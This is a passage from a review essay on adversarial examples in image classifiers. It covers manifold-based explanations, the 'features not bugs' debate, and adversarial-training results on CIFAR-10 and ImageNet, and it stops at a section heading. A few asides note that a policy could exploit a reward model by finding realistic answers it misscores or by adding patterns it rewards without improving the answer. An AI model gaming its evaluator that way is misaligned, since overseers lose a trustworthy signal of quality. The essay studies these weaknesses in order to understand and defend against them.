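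A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the α values, and it has to stay below 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so the weighted average has to be above 1/1.69, or 0.59. The network is therefore perfect only if every α is between 0.59 and 1. But a random point spreads its length fairly evenly over the 500 coordinates, so it tests little more than the plain average of the α values. After training on a million points, more than half of the values were outside the permitted range, yet the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. An attacker only has to shift an input's length towards coordinates with the wrong α.

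When every training step used fresh points instead, all 500 values ended up in the right range and the network had no errors on either sphere. But in another run, Gilmer and colleagues kept training a perfect network, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps even though the average loss fell. This happened because the loss depends on typical points and hardly at all on the worst ones.

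The spheres show that adversarial examples don't have to lie off the manifold. The codimension argument can't explain these errors, since the codimension is only 1. But such a low codimension also makes the spheres a poor model of images, because nearly every direction runs along the manifold. When Gilmer and colleagues reduced the space to 90 dimensions or fewer, their attack no longer found any errors.

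They also checked whether the same geometry applies to MNIST. On a high-dimensional sphere, any set of errors that random sampling would easily detect has to be close to most points. MNIST digits, however, vary much more in some directions than in others. A flat cut across the direction of greatest variance can separate off 1% of the digits and still be about 6.5 away from the average digit. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, but its errors were 1.3 away on average. A cut across a low-variance direction separated off 0.01% of the digits and was 0.084 away. On MNIST, the location of the errors matters more than their number, which fits the boundary tilting explanation better than the sphere results.

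### Letters and more data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. They attacked small convolutional networks with ordinary PGD and, for each adversarial example, searched for the closest image the program could draw. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

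Like Shamir and colleagues' attack distances, this is weak evidence of steep slopes off the manifold, because almost every direction leads off it. Within one font and class, a letter could vary in only six ways, while the image has 784 pixels.

Stutz and colleagues then let the attack change only the shift, shear, scale and rotation. They still found on-manifold adversarial examples, but these were much harder to find. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success of on-manifold attacks fell together, while ordinary attacks worked about as well. The same pattern appeared on handwritten characters and, less clearly, on pictures of clothing, for which the researchers had to approximate the manifold with a generative model. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also made the letter classifiers more accurate on new images, especially when data were scarce.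 Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization".

The spheres experiment complicates this conclusion, since a network with no measured test error still had on-manifold errors close to typical points. The results probably differ because the sphere inputs can vary in many more ways. Forty thousand images can cover six kinds of variation fairly well, but 50 million points are very sparse on a 499-dimensional sphere.

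Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, measured how the amount of training data needed for robustness grows with dimension. Their networks had to separate points drawn from two boxes, a task that a decision tree can solve. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the number of training points needed almost 100-fold, and at 500 dimensions even 10 million were not enough.

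The starting weights mattered as well. When Madan and colleagues retrained a robust 20-dimensional network from the same starting weights, attacks succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 99% when they used new ones. In the leftover-weights theorem, starting weights make a network vulnerable only in directions perpendicular to the data. The boxes have no such directions, so starting weights can apparently cause on-manifold errors too.

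### Crossing curves and rendered objects

*When adversarial examples are excusable* reports the best test so far of a standard image network on a known manifold. The network, a 34-layer ResNet, had to decide whether a curve in a 60-by-60-pixel drawing crosses itself. A program computes the correct answer for any drawing, including one an attacker has altered, so an attack can't appear to succeed by changing the correct answer.

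After training on 66 million drawings, the network was 98.75% accurate. The most effective on-manifold attack, which altered the numbers that generate the curve, reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. A pixel attack with an L2 size of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced it to 12.9%. The on-manifold errors also tended to be on drawings that look ambiguous to a person, whereas the pixel attack worked on almost any drawing.

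With enough data, the network had few on-manifold errors left but was still easy to fool off the manifold. This strongly supports the off-manifold account and the dimpled manifold model.

Madan and colleagues got a very different result with half a million rendered images of three-dimensional objects. They knew the full range of camera positions and lighting, and searched for errors within it. Camera movements averaging 1.8% of the camera's range caused a ResNet18 to misclassify 71% of the images it had first classified correctly. For a vision transformer, even smaller movements caused errors on 85%.

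However, the ResNet18 was only about 75% accurate on ordinary test images and the vision transformer only 58%, so it is not surprising that most images had an error nearby. The result is consistent with the claim by Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, and it shows that an optimiser can find many such errors when the evaluator is mediocre.

### Searching a generative model's latent space

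No program defines the manifold of photographs, so attackers use a generative model G, which turns a list of numbers z (the latent code) into an image. They find a code that reproduces the original photograph and then solve

maximise L(f(G(z + δ)), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η.

This is the usual attack, but it perturbs the latent code instead of the pixels. A small change to the code can alter an object's pose or shading, so the pixels may change considerably while the image still looks realistic.

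Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, built a dataset whose images lie exactly on a known manifold. They trained a generative model on a subset of ImageNet, replaced each photograph with the closest image the model could produce, and trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the replacements. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under pixel changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale and under small changes to the generative model's latent code.

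| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Against latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Against both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, so an evaluator that resists faint noise could still be easy to exploit with realistic inputs.

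The ordinary network's 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the 94.8% for crossing curves. One reason is probably data, since Lin and colleagues had 69,480 training images instead of 66 million, and their network was much less accurate even before the attack. Another is that their attack doesn't recompute the correct label, so some of the altered images may really have changed class or become so distorted that no answer is clearly right.

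Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes the usual method, which runs the model backwards to turn a photograph into a noisy latent code, then adjusts the code so that the denoised image fools the classifier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the denoising and directly changes the image's compressed code in a pretrained autoencoder. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) applies this kind of search to a driving system, looking for shadows and road textures that make it map the road wrongly even though the road layout stays the same.

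The resulting images are less certain to lie on the manifold of real photographs. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to judge images from three diffusion-based attacks and three attacks that change colours. No attack's images passed as unmodified. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also reports that some diffusion attacks replace large parts of the picture or leave visible artefacts, although others preserve its content and layout. Generative models make mistakes too, and an attack that searches a generative model's latent space may find those as easily as the classifier's mistakes.

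### Where the manifold ends

For natural images, the answer depends on how researchers approximate the manifold. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) treated the 500 principal components with the most variance as the manifold of CIFAR-10. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy against attacks confined to those components and 22% against attacks confined to the 500 with the least variance, so they concluded that on-manifold attacks are stronger. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold of the same dataset using an autoencoder with a 128-number code, and found that on-manifold attacks had to move images about six times as far as unrestricted attacks did.

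Both measurements could be right, because the two groups used the same name for different sets of changes. Other approximations of the manifold are even rougher. For example, *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) approximates a return to the manifold by resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels.

A more basic problem is that a manifold in the strict sense has no thickness, but real photographs contain sensor noise, compression artefacts and rounding errors. Rounding alone moves a photograph of 150,528 values an L2 distance of about 0.44 when it is stored at 8 bits per value. The average adversarial example for Shamir and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was only 0.149 from the original. A manifold thin enough to exclude such an example would also exclude most stored photographs.

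If we make the manifold thick enough to include rounding errors, it also includes these adversarial examples. They are extremely rare within it, because rounding would almost never produce the particular pattern that fools the network. But the thickened manifold has as many dimensions as the input space, and the spheres show that in so many dimensions errors can be extremely rare and still be close to typical inputs. So whether we call an adversarial example off-manifold or a rare on-manifold error depends partly on the thickness we choose.

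In the crossing-curves experiment, adding random noise with a typical L2 size of 4.8 to the training drawings thickened the manifold, so pixel changes with an L2 size of 0.15 fell well inside the range of the training data. Accuracy under that attack rose from 12.9% to 92.8%. On drawings with twice the resolution, accuracy was 88.5% against changes with an L2 size of 0.30, which is the same change per pixel. According to the paper, accuracy was lower because the volume to cover grows exponentially, so the defence needs more and more data and probably won't scale indefinitely.

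### A test that could decide

If the off-manifold account is right, on-manifold errors should become rare as data increase, and most of those that remain should be close calls, as they were for the curves. If real data behave more like the spheres, on-manifold errors should stay close to most inputs long after test error has become too small to measure. Tilted boundaries and reliance on the wrong cue could also produce errors among realistic inputs, but those errors should follow particular low-variance directions or features.

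A decisive experiment would need a known manifold and a program that recomputes the correct answer after every change, as in the curves task. It would also need a modern network, such as a large vision transformer, trained on enough data that ordinary errors are very rare. Researchers could then vary the manifold's dimension while keeping the number of pixels fixed, and compare on-manifold and off-manifold attacks at equal pixel distances. None of the experiments above combines all of these.

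It is also unclear which of the artificial tasks natural images resemble most. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* gives estimates of about 10 to 45 dimensions for a class of natural images, depending on the dataset and method. That is closer to the letters than to the spheres, but the method behind the higher figures underestimates the true dimension unless the sample is enormous. For a reward model, the dimension that matters is the number of ways a plausible answer can vary, which is probably far more than six. If it is in the hundreds, filtering out unrealistic answers may not protect the reward model, because a policy could find realistic answers that the model scores wrongly.

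## Whether adversarial perturbations carry real information about the labels

The explanations also disagree about what an adversarial perturbation contains. It may exploit an accident of one network's training, or it may contain a faint pattern that really does predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the second view. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse. They call such a pattern a non-robust feature. (Texture is a more visible example of a predictive cue that people tend to discount.)

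### Useful and robustly useful features

In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

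E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose we take two measurements from each picture, and the two classes are equally common. The first, x₁, is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The second, x₂, is 0.01 or −0.01, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. The scaled features are f₁ = x₁, with a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and f₂ = 100x₂, with a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.05 can move f₁ by only 0.05, which lowers its usefulness to 0.75, but can move f₂ by 5, which lowers its usefulness to −4.1.

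The most accurate classifier here relies only on the sign of x₂. It is right on 95% of ordinary pictures and never right under attack. A classifier that relies on x₁ is right 90% of the time with or without an attack, but the ordinary training loss doesn't take accuracy under attack into account.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature includes cases that the idea behind it does not. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. For example, a function could equal the robust feature on every real picture but change steeply just off the data manifold, so its fragility would have nothing to do with the data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives another such case, a robust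 and useful feature "contaminated" with a fragile and useless one. The case for the theory therefore depends on its experiments.

### Removing the fragile features

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 without non-robust features. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and treated the activations of its last hidden layer as robust features. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x. They gave the resulting image x's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores should keep its value from the random starting image, so it should no longer predict the label.

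They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | L2 attack of 0.25 | L2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
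| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made the network considerably more robust, so ordinary training doesn't always produce a fragile classifier. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the gap was larger in later tests. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). When the attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy and the network trained on the robust images kept 2.0%.

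Crawford and colleagues traced this gap to non-robust features that had come back. When they used the new network to build another set of images in the same way, the images looked like those built with an ordinary network. They argue that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will learn. Even an image built from robust features can contain fragile patterns that predict its label, and a network can learn to use them in ordinary training.

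### Learning from wrong labels

In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong class t, and used PGD to alter the image so that an ordinary network would classify it as t. The changes had an L2 size of at most 0.5, so people would hardly notice them. The researchers then labelled each altered image t and trained a new network only on these images, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person.

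When they chose t at random, the new network classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected by chance. On a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, it classified 87.9% correctly.

In a stricter version, t was always the next class in the list, so every image that looked like a cat was labeled "deer". A network trained on these images gave clean CIFAR-10 images their correct label 43.7% of the time. It gave them the next label, as it would if it had learned from the visible content, only 16.2% of the time. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies less on fragile features, the network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the next label 65.5% of the time.

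The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with the researchers' replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the result. Crawford and colleagues also reproduced it, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for next-class labels.

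Networks learn from the perturbations more reliably than they favor them over the visible content. In Nakkiran's version, which used L-infinity attacks and next-class labels, the new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the next class's label 40.4% of the time. It learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, though 23.7% is still well above chance.

### Leaked features and copied networks

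Robust features could explain part of the result for random labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the label until the attack pushes it slightly towards the target class, which creates a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only features that were provably robust, and it got 23.5% of clean test images right. When trained on the next-class images, the same kind of classifier got 6.8%, which is below chance. In those images the feature still matches the original class, because a shift of 0.1 can't reverse a value of 1 or −1, so a classifier that relies on it learns the wrong label for each class. The 43.7% accuracy from next-class labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust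 features than the 63.3% from random labels.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network is simply copying the old one. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and kept its wrong labels without changing any pixels. A new network trained only on these mislabeled images got 49.7% of the test images right. In another test, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled an 8. A new network trained on the clothing with these labels got 91% of real handwritten digits right.

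These results show that an accurate network's labels contain a lot of what it has learned, even when every label is wrong. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that the new network can't be copying weights, because the relabelling experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It must be copying features, as they hypothesized, and these features must predict the label in clean images, or they wouldn't help the new network classify them. In Wallace's mistakes, for example, a network might have called a horse on a green background a frog, and "green means frog" is a moderately good rule.

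They add that if copying were the whole explanation, any images labelled by the old network should teach the new one. Nakkiran had found a set of such images that didn't.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran changed the attack to fool one network and no others. He trained ten more networks from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack moved the image towards the target class for the network under attack, but towards the correct class for the other ten. The table compares these perturbations with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how a new network classified clean test images after training on the perturbed images, each labelled as the next class.

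| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | New network gives correct label | New network gives next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

So nearly every image also has an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one network. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs. These bugs are consistent with the theorem about leftover starting weights, in which the direction of attack depends on random numbers that no other network shares.

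As a side effect, his attack strengthens the evidence for the original class, which makes the last two columns harder to interpret. In this dataset the original class always goes with the wrong label, so the strengthened evidence alone could mislead the new network. Crawford and colleagues' replication largely removes this problem because they also tried the attack with random labels. The original class then doesn't predict the label, but a network could still learn from any trace of the target class. The network trained this way got 11.3% of clean test images right, close to chance.

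Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. After a ResNet18 was trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. It was still robust after one epoch, so it became fragile while memorising the wrong labels. This experiment resembles Tanay and Griffin's half-noise experiment, but uses a deep network.

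Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every bug would not remove them all.

### Tilting, dimples and interference

If adversarial examples came only from overfitting, the relabelling experiment should have failed. An overfitted classifier relies on patterns that separate the training images by coincidence, and a new network that learned those patterns would do no better than chance on test images. The experiment therefore counts against Tanay and Griffin's conjecture that deep networks mostly have type 2 adversarial examples, which come from tilting the decision boundary without gaining accuracy. It is consistent with their type 1 examples, which come from tilting that improves accuracy.

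In Ilyas and colleagues' mathematical example, tilting the boundary improves accuracy. Two classes follow normal distributions with averages μ and −μ, and the best classifier gives each direction a weight of μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance along it. Suppose one direction has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. Using the second direction raises accuracy from 84% to 98.7%, but it also reduces the distance from the average image to the boundary from 1 to 0.125, and this would be true even with unlimited data.

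Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment without appealing to useful features. In their dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary passes ε below the red images and ε above the blue ones. The attack moves red images down by 2ε and labels them blue, and moves blue images up by 2ε and labels them red. A new network's boundary first clings to these displaced images, then forms dimples that put each one on the side of its new label. If the dimples are again ε deep, the boundary ends up ε below the original red images and ε above the original blue ones, where it was in the first network. They say their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one based on features.

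Shamir and colleagues' explanation depends on the new boundary following the displaced images closely. A flat boundary at the height of the original sheet would separate the relabelled images just as well, but every clean image would lie exactly on it and belong to neither class. The explanation also doesn't easily account for Nakkiran's perturbations, which move images across the first network's boundary too. By the same geometry, a new network should learn from them, but it doesn't. Shamir and colleagues would have to add that only some off-manifold directions are easy for another network to learn, which reintroduces the idea of shared features.

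Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. A new network could learn to associate the combination that imitates a cat with the label "cat". If its features overlap in a similar way, a real cat would partly activate the same combination. Nakkiran's perturbations would then fail to teach a new network the labels because they rely on overlaps that only one network has. This explanation is plausible, but Gorton and Lewis give it only one line in a table of phenomena and don't test it. It is partly compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, since the features are real in both, but Gorton and Lewis attribute the fragility to how the network stores them.

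### What transfer shows

Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues predicted, more specifically, that they transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. They used a ResNet-50 to perturb images toward the next class, labeled the images as that class, and trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained on the original images instead. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern, since they don't transfer and networks learn little from them that helps classify ordinary images.

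This is good evidence that transferable perturbations contain something that many networks learn, but how useful it is depends on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They used them for supervised training and for three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked-image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features.

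Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method and are not really useful.

These features may still predict the labels. In a non-robust image, almost everything visible comes from a random starting image and is unrelated to the label. A method that never sees the labels will mostly learn this visible content, because a faint pattern helps little with filling in a patch or removing noise. The results do show that networks don't necessarily learn these features just because they are in the data. Supervised training learns them because they help it predict the labels.

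### How much is bug and how much is feature

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often an ordinary attack uses each weakness. For every network they attacked, they trained four more from different starting weights and measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average output on an image. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between a clean image from the original class and one from the target class. A score near 0 means the perturbation barely affected the other networks, so it was a bug, while a score near 1 means it changed their output about as much as a real change of class would.

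The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Attack limit (0-to-255 scale) | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
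| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

Small attacks on ordinary networks mostly used bugs, and larger ones mostly used shared features. The 0.2% at a limit of 8 means that PGD can succeed without bugs once the limit is large enough to change the features. Bugs aren't rare at that size, since Nakkiran found one for 98.6% of images.

SAM made bugs much less common but hardly changed how easily the shared features could be manipulated. The average L2 change needed to manipulate them was 0.38 for both ordinary training and SAM, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. As a result, SAM raised accuracy under an attack of size 1 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at size 5 the ordinary and SAM-trained networks both had an accuracy of 0.7%.

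The bugs were also unstable. After the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 86% of Nakkiran-style adversarial examples went back to their original label, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the target label. An evaluator that averaged its scores over several slightly altered copies of an input might therefore resist bugs fairly well, unless an attacker took the averaging into account.

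### What a more accurate evaluator would learn

If all adversarial examples were bugs, better training methods could remove them from an evaluator without reducing its accuracy. If they instead come from features that predict the label, a more accurate evaluator trained the same way should use those features more. The evidence supports both causes, but predictive features seem to matter more for attacks of the usual sizes. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When images contain sparse robust features and dense non-robust features, ordinary gradient descent provably learns mainly the non-robust ones, and adversarial training suppresses them.

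Changing the objective can be expensive. In Ilyas and colleagues' example with normal distributions, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if each variance σ² were

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. With λ = 4, the weights in the numerical example change from 1 and 40 to about 0.69 and 0.36. The boundary moves from 0.125 to 0.93 away from the average image, but accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 85%.

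Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset in which a robust feature is enough to classify every example correctly, but ordinary training still produces a classifier that uses a fragile one. Adversarial training there finds a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Any loss of accuracy depends on whether the fragile features carry information that the robust ones lack.

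Changing the data is difficult, as the return of non-robust features in the robust dataset showed. For a reward model, developers would have to find patterns that predict which answer people prefer but that a policy can add without improving the answer. Such a pattern may be good evidence of quality in answers that nobody has optimised. Once a policy learns to add it, the pattern is no longer evidence of quality, but the reward model will still reward it.

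## What better training has removed so far

The explanations differ on how many adversarial examples better training can remove, and on how much accuracy a network should lose as a result. Image classification is the best place to test these predictions, because researchers have trained networks against strong attacks since 2017 and measured the results in a standard way.

### Training against the worst case

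Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the permitted distance ε:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x and labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is training. If the result is close to zero, almost no image has an adversarial example within ε.

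One step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 goes as follows, with pixels on the 0-to-255 scale:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within 8 of the original.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2, to raise the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and their original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, then discard the attacked images.

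The next batch uses new attacks on the updated network. Danskin's theorem implies that step 4 lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but in practice the loss fell steadily.

The attack in step 2 has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step attacks in 2014. When Mądry and colleagues did the same with a large ε, their networks overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. When they trained on PGD instead, their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tested at ε = 0.3.

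### CIFAR-10 since 2017

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It generally excludes defences that rely on randomness, because these often just make gradients harder to use, and it lowers a network's score if someone finds a better attack. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 entries, where attacks may change each pixel by up to 8.

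| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| With extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Larger network and extra images, 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| With 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% themselves, and years of better attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points. Many other defences did much worse, and four published ones in the same table keep less than 2%.

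Much of the later progress came from data. The WideResNet-70-16 architecture reached 57.1% accuracy under attack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, 65.9% with extra photographs, and 70.7% with 50 million synthetic images. Its accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 85.3% to 91.1% and then 93.3%.

The last row is still the record. Bunzel (*VanillaBench*, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard and found no entry in this category from after 2024. He ranks a different network first, with 75.3%, but RobustBench has since listed it at 73.1% because a stronger attack made more of its answers wrong. Two years without a new record could mean that the problem has become very hard, or that researchers have lost interest in a small dataset.

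### ImageNet

Attacks on ImageNet networks can usually change each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, half the CIFAR-10 limit. In RobustBench's 2026 release, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 0%, an adversarially trained one from 2019 has 29.2%, and the best network has 59.7%.

The highest published figure, which is not in that table, is 71.0% under AutoAttack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with a vision transformer of about a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with one-step attacks, then switched briefly to full-size images and three-step attacks. One-step training had failed for Mądry and colleagues, but Wang, Li and colleagues used a smaller perturbation limit and finished with the stronger attacks.

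### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks are nearly always less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, but the size of the gap depends on which networks are compared. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with the best ordinary network for each dataset and found average gaps of 12.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (for the attacks above) and 17.9 on ImageNet. Some of that gap arises because the best ordinary networks have better architectures and more training data. When the robust networks were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the average gaps were 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

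A cleaner test compares ordinary and adversarial training on the same network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this on ImageNet with three sizes of a transformer called XCiT. With ordinary training, their accuracies on unperturbed images were 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained versions at 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8%, so adversarial training lowered accuracy by 7.7 to 8.9 points.

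The loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness isn't fixed, though. On CIFAR-10, ordinary and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017, which shows that a network can learn much more from robust features than the early results suggested. The current record holder's ordinary accuracy is only about one point below that of the leaderboard's ordinary network. But the ordinary network is much smaller and had far less data, so the comparison doesn't establish that robustness now requires almost no loss of accuracy.

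### Attacks that training left out

Adversarial training protects best against the attack it uses. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

Some of the protection extends to other kinds of change. Wang and colleagues trained only against L-infinity attacks, but their network beat the previous best networks trained that way by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes to all pixels. Architecture also affects how far the protection extends. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed the training scheme and replaced the first layer of vision transformers, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. These changes improved robustness to L1 and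 L2 attacks even more than to the L-infinity attacks used in training.

Adversarial training improves average accuracy on a test set of CIFAR-10 images with simulated natural disturbances, but it can reduce accuracy on particular disturbances. On images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones.

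The gap between robust networks and people is bigger for larger changes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched an image generator for pictures that two of them confidently labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

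The result near 50% is weaker evidence against robust networks than it seems, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers. Exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so the average over the four has to be 50%. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than its rivals. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3%. So robust networks still make many errors that people don't, on pictures that are far from any particular photograph but that people classify fairly consistently.

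### More compute, and images that people misread

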